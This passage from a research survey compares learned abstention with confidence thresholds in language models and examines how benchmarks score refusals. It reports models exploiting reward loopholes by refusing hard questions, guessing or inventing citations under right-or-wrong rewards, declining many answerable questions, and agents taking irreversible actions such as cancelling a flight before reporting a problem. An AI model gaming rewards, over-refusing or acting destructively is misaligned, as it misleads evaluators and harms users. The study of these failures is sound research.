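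| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier term, accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, where giving up raises expected reward the most. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which amounts to a refusal. The logarithmic term did more harm because giving up has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

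Training doesn't always lead models to exploit the loophole. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the hard questions was 31.9% with the double Brier term and 32.3% with the correctness reward. On a more difficult set, the double Brier term reduced accuracy to almost zero, so testing only on the first set would have missed the problem.

Tan and colleagues also show how safe rewards relate to the error penalty λ. Stating a confidence of c is equivalent to choosing to answer at every threshold below c and to abstain at every threshold above it. A developer can therefore score the stated confidence by applying the ordinary points rule at each threshold t, with penalty λ = t/(1 − t), and taking a weighted average. They prove that every safe reward, meaning one a model can't gain by gaming, has this form, apart from constants added to the scores for right and wrong answers. RLCR's reward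 is the average with weight 2·(1 − t), so low thresholds count more than high ones.

The weights don't change the best report, but they affect which mistakes remain after imperfect training. Concentrating the weight on low thresholds tended to leave models overconfident, and moving it towards high thresholds reduced their overconfidence. The most cautious of the tested rewards gives every threshold equal weight. On the difficult mathematics set, it cut accuracy on easy questions to 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR's reward, even though it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

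## Does learning to abstain beat a threshold?

Che and colleagues' remedy removes abstention from training and uses a threshold instead. This gives up whatever a model might gain by learning to answer and to decline together. Researchers debated the size of that gain in classifiers for years before the question came up for language models.

### Training the gate with the predictor

*Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) trains a two-label classifier with a penalty for declining as well as for errors. Minimising the total penalty directly is hard because it jumps whenever a case crosses a boundary. The paper proposes minimising a convex loss instead, because standard methods can find its minimum. The classifier still uses a threshold on its own score, declining when the score is too close to the border between the two labels.

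*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) trains a predictor h, whose sign gives the label, and a separate rejector r, which abstains whenever its value is zero or less. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, c for an abstention and 0 for a right answer. Chow's rule needs no separate rejector if the predictor gives the true probabilities. A simple predictor doesn't, so a threshold on its score can reject the wrong inputs.

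Suppose cases lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10. Below 4 the label is a coin toss, from 4 to 6 it is always negative, and above 6 it is always positive. The best single cut is at 6, and it gets 20% of cases wrong. Declining everything below 4 would leave 60% coverage and no errors. But the predictor's confidence score is the distance from the cut, so a threshold on it rejects a band around 6, where the labels are certain. Rejecting 40% of cases this way removes those between 4 and 8 and raises selective risk from 20% to 33%. Moving the threshold can't help, because the coin tosses at 3 and the certain cases at 9 are equally far from the cut.

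To train the pair, Cortes and colleagues also needed a convex substitute. With y = +1 or −1 for the true label, theirs is

max( 1 + ½·(r − y·h), c·(1 − r/(1 − 2c)), 0 ).

The first term is large when the system accepts a case and mislabels it, and the second grows as r falls and the system abstains. They prove that if h and r can be any functions, the pair with the lowest average loss makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. In their experiments, some learned pairs did notably better than the best earlier method that used a threshold on the predictor's score.

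### Networks with a built-in gate

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) brought joint training to deep networks. The paper argues for it by analogy with an exam on ten topics in which each student chooses five questions to answer. If Alice studies only the five easiest topics and Bob studies all ten, Alice should get the better grade. Similarly, a network that will label only 70% of photographs could use its capacity on those.

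SelectiveNet has three outputs on top of a shared body. The first predicts the label, and the second decides whether to accept the case. Half of the training loss is the selective risk plus 32 times the square of any shortfall from the target coverage. The other half comes from the third output, which labels every training photograph. Without it, the network would settle on a convenient subset of the photographs before the body had learned useful features. The developer discards this output after training. Each target coverage requires training a new network.

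Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, added one extra label for abstention and trained the network like a gambler at a horse race. The network divides its money among the ordinary labels and can hold some back by putting it on the abstention label. Money on the right label pays o times the amount bet, money on wrong labels is lost, and money held back keeps its value. Training maximises the average logarithm of the money left after each race. Suppose the payoff is 2.2 and the gambler favours one label, with the remaining chance spread thinly over the others. A gambler who is 90% sure of that label should bet 82% and keep 18%, while one who is 60% sure should bet 27%. If no label has a chance above 1/2.2, or 45%, the gambler should keep everything.

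The table gives selective risk on the ten-class photographs of CIFAR-10. The threshold is on an ordinary network's highest label probability.

| Coverage | Threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

Both trained gates seem to beat the threshold at most coverages, but at 70% SelectiveNet makes only about 7 fewer errors in 7,000 photographs. The Deep Gamblers network also makes fewer errors when it labels everything, so some of its lead doesn't come from abstaining. The table doesn't show whether the same is true of SelectiveNet, because Geifman and El-Yaniv trained it only for coverages from 70% to 95%, and its figure at full coverage appears to be the ordinary network's.

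Liu and colleagues had already doubted that the gate produced the gains. The best reserve depends only on the label probabilities, so it can be calculated without training a network to output it. They attributed the gains to a better internal representation of the photographs, in which the classes were further apart.

As in reward training, the network could collapse into abstaining on every input, which happened on CIFAR-10 when the payoff was below 6.3. They fixed this by training it as an ordinary classifier for the first 100 passes through the data and only then letting it abstain.

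### Swapping the gate

A network trained with its own gate still gives a probability for every label. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) points out that the highest of these probabilities can serve as a confidence score for any such network. Researchers can therefore keep the jointly trained network and replace its gate with a threshold on this score.

In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Feng, Ahmed and colleagues took networks trained to select, discarded their learned gates, and ranked their predictions by the networks' own label scores. This lowered selective risk at every coverage on every data set they tried, without extra computation. The predictions did not change, so the gates must have ranked the errors less well than the label scores did. Joint training had helped by producing a better classifier. Feng and colleagues improved the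 results further by adding a training term based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the labels. This term doesn't need a gate either.

Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet, two methods that learn to abstain, did not consistently beat a threshold on an ordinary network. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) reports what share of photographs each method could cover at a fixed error rate. On CIFAR-10 with a target of 1%, the threshold covered 67.2%, Deep Gamblers 66.4% and SelectiveNet 64.5%. On photographs of house numbers with a target of 0.5%, Deep Gamblers covered 81.6%, SelectiveNet 79.2% and the threshold 77.3%. The paper's own method, which trains a separate decision for each label, covered more than all three in both cases. According to the paper, it was the first to beat a plain threshold by more than a trivial margin.

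*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) tries to improve the learned gate by training it to follow the plain score, the highest label probability. On ImageNet, this gate did much better than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, even when those two used the plain score, but it had no such lead on a smaller set of photographs in 100 classes. The researchers credit the ImageNet result partly to better training of the whole model, so the result doesn't show that the gate itself improved.

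These results are consistent with the example of the cases on a line. A straight cut gives only a case's distance from the cut, whereas a deep network's label probabilities already contain much of the information a gate needs. A second model can still help when those probabilities are unreliable, as Kamath and colleagues' calibrator did on unfamiliar questions, but they trained it after the answering model was finished.

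### A point and a curve

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind R-Tuning) ran a similar comparison for language models. The two approaches had been hard to compare because researchers scored them differently. Moving a model's confidence threshold traces a whole risk-coverage curve, but a model trained to abstain has no threshold to move, so it has one coverage and one selective risk, which make a single point on the same chart.

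They illustrate the difficulty with two models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks better on hallucination because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second looks better on accuracy, with right answers to 72% of all questions compared with 4.95%. On the points scale, the second scores higher at any error penalty λ below about 8.4.

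None of these scores shows which model is better at choosing what to decline. If the second model answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, it might also get 99% right. A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing at random.

Each common score also implicitly sets a value on refusals. Accuracy over all questions implies λ = 0, and the score used for TruthRL implies λ = 1. The hallucination rate counts a refusal the same as a right answer, which corresponds to the limit of very large λ.

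Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the two approaches at matched coverage. If the trained model answers 600 of 1,000 questions, they take the other system's 600 most confident answers and compare the error rates. Selecting those answers requires no knowledge of which are right. However, someone deploying the system would have to set the threshold before the questions arrive, and could miss the intended coverage. In the SelectiveNet experiments, a threshold that accepted 75% of the training photographs accepted only 64% of new ones. Setting the threshold on photographs not used in training, which need no labels, corrects most of this gap.

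### Two ways to make fewer errors

A system can have lower risk at a given coverage because it answers better or because it is better at withholding answers that would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing how the starting model and the finished system handle each question.

Let c be coverage and r₀ the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. Answering ability, A, is the number of errors that the system corrects minus the number of right answers that it spoils, divided by the number of questions it answers. Distinguishing ability, D, is the share of declined questions that the starting model had got wrong. Then

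selective risk = r₀/c − A − D·(1 − c)/c.

Suppose the starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and two systems each answer 70. The first applies a threshold to the starting model's answers. Of the 30 it withholds, 24 are wrong, which leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 22.9%. The second is a model trained to abstain. It also declines 24 questions that the starting model got wrong and 6 that it got right. Among the 70 it answers, it corrects 6 of the starting model's errors but gets 2 questions wrong that the starting model got right, so 12 errors remain, or 17.1%. Both systems have D = 80%. The difference in error rate comes entirely from A, which is zero for the threshold and 4/70, or 5.7%, for the trained model.

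D scores every refusal by the starting model's answer. If the model learns an answer during training but declines to give it, D still counts the refusal as good.

Zhang and colleagues first applied the formula to TruthRL, which rewards a model for abstaining rather than giving a wrong answer. They compared it with thresholds on the starting model in nine settings, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The threshold's distinguishing ability averaged 59.5% with token probability, 74.8% when the model judged its own answer, and 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures how far ten sampled answers disagree in meaning. TruthRL averaged 84.3%, and semantic entropy scored higher than TruthRL in six of the nine settings. TruthRL's answering ability averaged 5.1% and was positive in all nine.

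With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, both systems answered 72.7% of the questions. The threshold system got 22.1% of its answers wrong and TruthRL got 16.2% wrong. Better answers lowered TruthRL's error rate by 6.1 points, but it chose which questions to refuse slightly less well, which raised the rate by 0.2 points.

Two systems with nearly equal average D can still differ widely in risk at low coverage, because the formula multiplies D by (1 − c)/c. With Qwen3-8B on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, both systems answered only 20% of questions, so each point of D changed the risk by about four points. TruthRL was one point behind on D and 1.2 points ahead on A. Its risk was 31.5%, compared with 28.5% for the threshold on the starting model.

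### Accuracy first, threshold afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train only for better answers and use a threshold to decide when the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They first trained the model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then added a confidence score to the trained model. The two main scores were semantic entropy and the output of a probe, a logistic regression on the network's internal state at the end of its response.

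The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, and the models had no documents to consult. The comparison included TruthRL with three abstention rewards; R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to label its answers as sure or unsure; and UCPO, which adjusts the credit for abstaining based on the other responses in the group. Every method started from the same models and used the same training questions.

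Each row of the table matches the coverage of one abstention-trained method. The figures are selective risks averaged over the nine settings.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
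| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold applied to a model with no extra training. That is a poor result for both, although neither test was ideal. UCPO's own experiments used mathematics problems. R-Tuning's "I am sure" could have supplied an adjustable confidence score, but Zhang and colleagues counted "I am unsure" as a refusal, as is usual.

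TruthRL beat a threshold on the starting model by about 4 points on average, but a threshold on the accuracy-trained models did better than TruthRL. With the probe, the accuracy-trained models had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and beat it in 17 of 27 comparisons. With semantic entropy, their mean risk was only 0.2 points lower.

The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model, where accuracy training with the probe won all nine comparisons, by 5 points on average. On the other two models it won 8 of 18, and TruthRL's mean risk was 0.3 points lower. The evidence therefore clearly favours the threshold for the reasoning model, but the two methods nearly tie on the others. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each trained model and no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

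A language model marked the answers. It agreed with human judgement on 91% of 300 checked responses, and 25 of its 27 mistakes were right answers marked wrong. These 25 mistakes were spread about equally across the starting models, the accuracy-trained models and TruthRL. The true risks are therefore probably lower than the table shows, and the order of the methods is probably much the same.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but it often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it to each trained model. A developer who reuses an old probe or relies on token probability could lose some of the benefit of the training. Even so, accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched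 coverage.

### Trying to steer coverage with the reward

With TruthRL, the nearest equivalent to moving a threshold is to retrain with a different abstention reward, but this gave little control over coverage. Between rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered 38% of questions with the lowest reward and 46% with the highest, although a higher reward for abstaining should make it answer fewer.

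In tests of Qwen2.5-7B with a wider range of abstention rewards, the model answered nearly everything at −1, where an abstention earns the same as an error. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9. Further increases in the reward had little effect or moved coverage up and down unpredictably.

Under the ternary reward, an abstention reward of −0.9 means the model should decline only questions it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. The jump probably comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives every abstention reward above −1 the same effect in groups with no right answer.

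The reward can change coverage, as it did by 18 points in the original TruthRL experiments. But a developer can't know in advance by how much, and each attempt requires a training run.

### When learned abstention is worth having

A model trained to abstain needs no second system when people use it, so developers can release it as a single file, and it can still abstain if users never install a gate to filter its answers. Semantic entropy requires ten more responses to each question. A probe adds very little computation but needs access to the network's internal states. A model trained to abstain can also explain why it is declining, as Abstain-R1 learned to do for faulty questions.

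Learned abstention also had the lower risk in some settings. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL's risk was 1.4 to 2.4 points lower than that of accuracy training with the probe across all three rewards. With Llama on PopQA at a reward of 0, it was 2.9 points lower. In such cases, an owner who is content with the coverage that training produces may reasonably choose learned abstention.

A threshold can also be applied to a model that has learned to abstain. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers of Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL and used it to withhold the doubtful ones. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination was competitive with accuracy training plus a probe at low coverage and sometimes better, but it did worse close to TruthRL's own coverage. On TriviaQA the two curves largely overlapped. The combined system cannot answer more often than TruthRL alone, because there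 is no answer to release when the model declines, so higher coverage requires retraining.

All of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and from short factual questions that the models answered from memory. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models, for systems that retrieve documents and for agents. Agents pose a particular problem for a threshold on finished answers, because an agent that edits files or sends messages may do damage before there is an answer to withhold.

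## How benchmarks score a refusal

Comparing two systems at matched coverage avoids deciding how much a refusal should count, but at least one of the systems needs a confidence score. Public benchmarks usually rank models by a single number instead. Any such number assigns relative weights to right answers, wrong answers and refusals, even if the benchmark's designers never chose those weights.

### Two models and five scores

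Suppose models A and B take the same 100-question test. A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10. B gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40.

| Score | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 50% | A |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 30 | 40 | B |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 67% | 83% | B |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 30% | 10% | B |
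| Wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly | 75% | 20% | B |

On the points scale, A scores 60 − 30λ and B scores 50 − 10λ, so they tie at λ = 0.5. A gives 10 more right answers than B and 20 more wrong ones, so it is the better model only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than half the credit for a right one. With the same responses, A therefore wins on accuracy (λ = 0) and B wins on right minus wrong (λ = 1).

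The last two measures are both called "hallucination rate". Zhang and colleagues used the first when they compared trained abstention with thresholds. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the second. A's hallucination rate is either 30% or 75%, depending on the measure, and a published figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

The second definition can also penalise an improvement. Suppose B learns to correctly answer ten questions it used to decline. It now has 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals, and its hallucination rate has risen from 20% to 25%. The number of errors is the same, but the denominator has fallen from 50 to 40 because it excludes right answers. The definition counts every question without a right answer as one the model doesn't know, even though the model could have answered some of the questions it declined.

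### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading encourages models to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. They prove that under this kind of grading refusing is never the best response, whatever the model believes, because some answer has a chance of being right. This is Chow's rule with the error penalty at zero. Adding a search engine doesn't change the result, because guessing still scores better on average than refusing when the search finds nothing.

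Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to pretraining, because the text includes facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. They prove that a calibrated model trained this way must get at least roughly as large a share of such facts wrong as the share that appears only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. A model could avoid these errors by answering from a fixed list of facts and declining everything else. Later training could also teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the limited progress on this, though not for creating the errors.

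"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two well-known leaderboards, and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, in which a software patch either passes its tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade, on a scale of 1 to 10, replies to real users' requests. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help with the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. An honest refusal could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

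The ten benchmarks are a selection of prominent tests, not a random sample. One of the two leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. But Kalai and colleagues focus on the scores that attract attention. They expect extra hallucination tests to achieve little as long as most prominent benchmarks penalise refusals, and they want those benchmarks to adopt open rubrics.

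### From grading to training

The proof is about the best strategy for a test. It explains how models behave only if developers train models towards what the tests reward and that training makes models guess.

Experiments provide good evidence that right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing. In the TruthRL experiments, a binary reward almost eliminated refusals, while a ternary reward made them far more common. *AbstentionBench* reports weaker evidence of the same effect in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on human preferences made the models decline more unanswerable questions of most kinds. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made them decline fewer. The paper suggests that the clear-cut reward may be the cause, but this stage also trained the models on different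 material, mainly mathematics and precise instructions.

The evidence that benchmarks shape training is weaker. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on many of the ten tests. This shows that developers care about the scores, but it doesn't show which rewards they use in training. Pressure from shared benchmarks also can't explain why models differ so much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions, although both come from OpenAI.

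Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination, but their analysis doesn't separate the two in practice. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to do so with 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third for obscure ones and a third for sources that didn't exist. A model that invents citations only because it lacks knowledge should behave similarly on the last two groups, since it is unlikely to remember an obscure source and can't remember one that doesn't exist.

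Naboulsi tested twelve copies of open models from different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased inventions in the further-trained models but not in the pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Contrary to a prediction Naboulsi made before collecting data, the rise was not largest where inventing a source was most tempting, and adding three more models didn't change this. The test could have missed a real effect, since with twelve models it had only a 73% chance of detecting one of the expected size.

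Naboulsi concludes that rewards may cause models to guess, but that models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations they can't supply. Settling this would require changing the reward during training. TruthRL did that for short factual questions and found a large effect, so rewards can produce guessing. How much of the guessing in commercial models comes from benchmark scores is unknown, because their developers don't publish the rewards they use.

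### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

Some benchmarks do separate refusals from errors. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, with 4,326 short factual questions that each have a single answer. A language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One summary score, the F-score, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For c right answers and a attempts on N questions, it works out as

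F = 2c / (N + a).

Model A narrowly beats model B, with an F-score of 63.2% to 62.5%. An extra answer raises the score if its chance of being right is above half the model's current F-score. For A that threshold is 32%, which implies an error penalty of about 0.46, just below the 0.5 at which the two models tie. Because the threshold falls with the score, the F-score encourages the most guessing from the lowest-scoring models. A model with an F-score of 20% gains from any answer that has more than a 10% chance of being right.

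In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis set the penalty explicitly. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than being wrong. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is

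100 · (right − wrong) / all questions.

This is the points score with λ = 1, except that answers with too little detail count as partly correct and earn 0. At launch in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it rare in practice, because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

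Their results also show that the hallucination rate can be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, because it declined so many of the questions it couldn't answer. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, and its rate implies that it got about 22% wrong, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong.

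Scores have since risen quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier version of the ranking with 33, according to Artificial Analysis, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October the company replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, a different model led the new version on each measure.

| Measure | Leader | Result |
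|---|---|---|
| Right minus wrong | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first two leaders closely resemble models A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on right minus wrong, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable is better if λ is below about 0.5, and Carbon is better if λ is higher. Gemini 4 Argon made so few errors that it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly to miss the top three on right minus wrong.

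A model can also have the lowest hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. This means it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right. Its score was outside the top three, and with so few errors, that is possible only if it failed to answer more than half of the test. A model that small probably knew far fewer than half of the answers.

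### Questions that nobody can answer

AA-Omniscience uses only questions with known answers. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built at Meta in 2025, also tests whether models decline questions with no definite answer. For example, a user might state a drug dose per kilogram and ask how much to give a dog, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 data sets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones.

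The benchmark measures abstention mainly by recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision, the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. A model that refuses everything would get perfect recall, but the researchers focused on recall because precision was generally high among the 20 models they tested.

Recall ranged from almost 100% on a set of well-known mysteries to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Model size made almost no difference, even between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two models trained to reason at length had 24% lower recall on average than the ordinary models from which they were made. Recall fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the training had raised accuracy. Letting one of these models reason for longer improved its accuracy further but left recall unchanged on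 one set and lowered it on another.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. One model invented the missing information in a mathematics problem and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often do not abstain on the unsolvable ones.

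*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers told the models that information might be missing and to abstain if it was. The reasoning models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while their non-reasoning versions did better on the unanswerable ones overall. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to detect that something was missing, but they kept going. When the researchers trained four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The weakness therefore seems to come from how developers train reasoning models rather than from reasoning itself.

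Pan and colleagues tested three commercial models on six data sets, one for each kind of unanswerable question in the benchmark. The table gives recall, then precision.

| Why the question has no definite answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% / 89% | 96% / 92% | 83% / 86% |
| It is unclear what the user means | 100% / 79% | 84% / 88% | 96% / 98% |
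| The answer may have changed since training | 73% / 77% | 36% / 77% | 20% / 100% |
| The problem lacks a necessary detail | 62% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 62% / 100% |
| The question rests on a false premise | 56% / 83% | 59% / 74% | 67% / 88% |
| The answer depends on personal opinion | 86% / 100% | 93% / 93% | 100% / 100% |

All three models missed at least a third of the false premises and almost a third or more of the missing details. The low recall on outdated facts is harder to interpret because AbstentionBench counts a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the models it originally tested had finished training. A newer model may know the new answer, and giving it would lower the model's recall. The samples also seem to have been small, since every recall figure in the last row is a multiple of one fourteenth. A single question could therefore move the result by about seven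 percentage points.

Some models released since then decline far more often, which makes recall an even poorer guide. *EarthRecord* (2026) had agents use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land use, and allowed them to answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. GPT-6 Astra declined in all 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient, and GPT-6 Sol declined in 35. But on questions that required recognising something in an image, Astra declined 38.8% of the time and Sol 4.6%. Overall, only about 29% of Astra's refusals were on questions with insufficient evidence, compared with about 78% of Sol's. When Astra declined a recognition question, it usually had not looked at an image, so it could not have determined whether the evidence was sufficient.

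Results on the Arctic questions were similar. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one should make a model with knowledge of the subject much more likely to abstain, but it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically reliable for just two of the eight models, including ChatGPT Astra, whose abstention rate rose from 63% to 74%. Scored on recall alone, Astra would look good at spotting questions without a right answer, although it also declined most questions that had one.

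Even precision doesn't measure how many refusals were needless, because AbstentionBench labels each question without regard to whether the model can answer it. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a model can spot a faulty question than of whether it can recognize the limits of its own knowledge.

### Agents that should stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. When told to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, some agents cancelled the flight first, then found that no suitable seat existed and reported the problem. The final message looks like a sensible refusal, but the user has lost the original flight.

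One benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is safe to carry out. The other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask a question, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two contradictory records. In 37% of the pairs, the agent can discover the problem only after it has started work. A program checks whether the agent took any action that changes data, and a language model judges the agent's final message. For tasks that involve such actions, a refusal counts only if the agent also took none of them.

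An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the first task and declines the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. If an agent ignores the tasks' content and acts with probability q, it passes with probability q·(1 − q), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at declining them. The tests predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

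Scoring in pairs prevents a model from doing well by refusing often, but it also gives the two possible mistakes equal weight. An agent fails the pair whether it asks an unnecessary question about the first task or wrongly carries out the second. The score of Liu and colleagues therefore penalizes cancelling a traveller's only flight as much as needlessly asking which seat they would like.

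## Stating the cost of an error, and who decides it

Most travellers would consider a lost flight worse than an unneeded question about seats. A benchmark has to set a balance between these two mistakes, but a system's users may want a different one. Whether they can get it depends on whether the balance is set in the training data or reward, by a threshold on the model's confidence, or by stating in the prompt how bad each mistake is.

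| Place | Who chooses | What can change later | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels or reward | The developer who trains the model | Little, without retraining | The refusals, but not the penalty behind them |
| Threshold on a confidence score | Whoever runs the system, often a company using another developer's model | The threshold, at any time and for each use | Nothing, unless the operator shows the threshold or the score |
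| Statement in the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt, either the user or the company behind the product | The wording, for every question | The rule, if the user wrote it, but not whether the model follows it |

Choices made in training are the hardest for users to see. Yang, Cheng and their colleagues chose labelling rules that imply very different penalties for errors, but a user who reads "I don't know" can't tell which rule produced it.

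An operator can easily change a threshold, but needs a confidence score to apply it to. If the model's supplier returns only text, the operator has to sample several answers or prompt the model for a confidence estimate to get one. Stating the cost of an error in the prompt requires neither a score nor retraining, but it works only if the model adjusts its decisions to that cost.

### One model in two uses

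Suppose the same model answers trivia questions in a game and drug-dose questions on a hospital ward. In the game, a wrong answer loses a quarter of what a right one earns, so λ = 0.25 and the abstention threshold is 0.2. On the ward, a wrong answer cancels out nine right ones, so λ = 9 and the threshold is 0.9.

For simplicity, suppose the model's confidence is accurate and follows the same pattern in both uses. Out of 100 questions, it has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40, 80% on each of 20, 60% on each of another 20 and 30% on each of the last 20. The table shows the expected results.

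| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Needless refusals | Warranted refusals | Game score | Ward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 65 | −180 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 62.5 | −60 |
| 0.75 | 54 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 52.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 2 | 34 | 26 | 37.5 | 20 |

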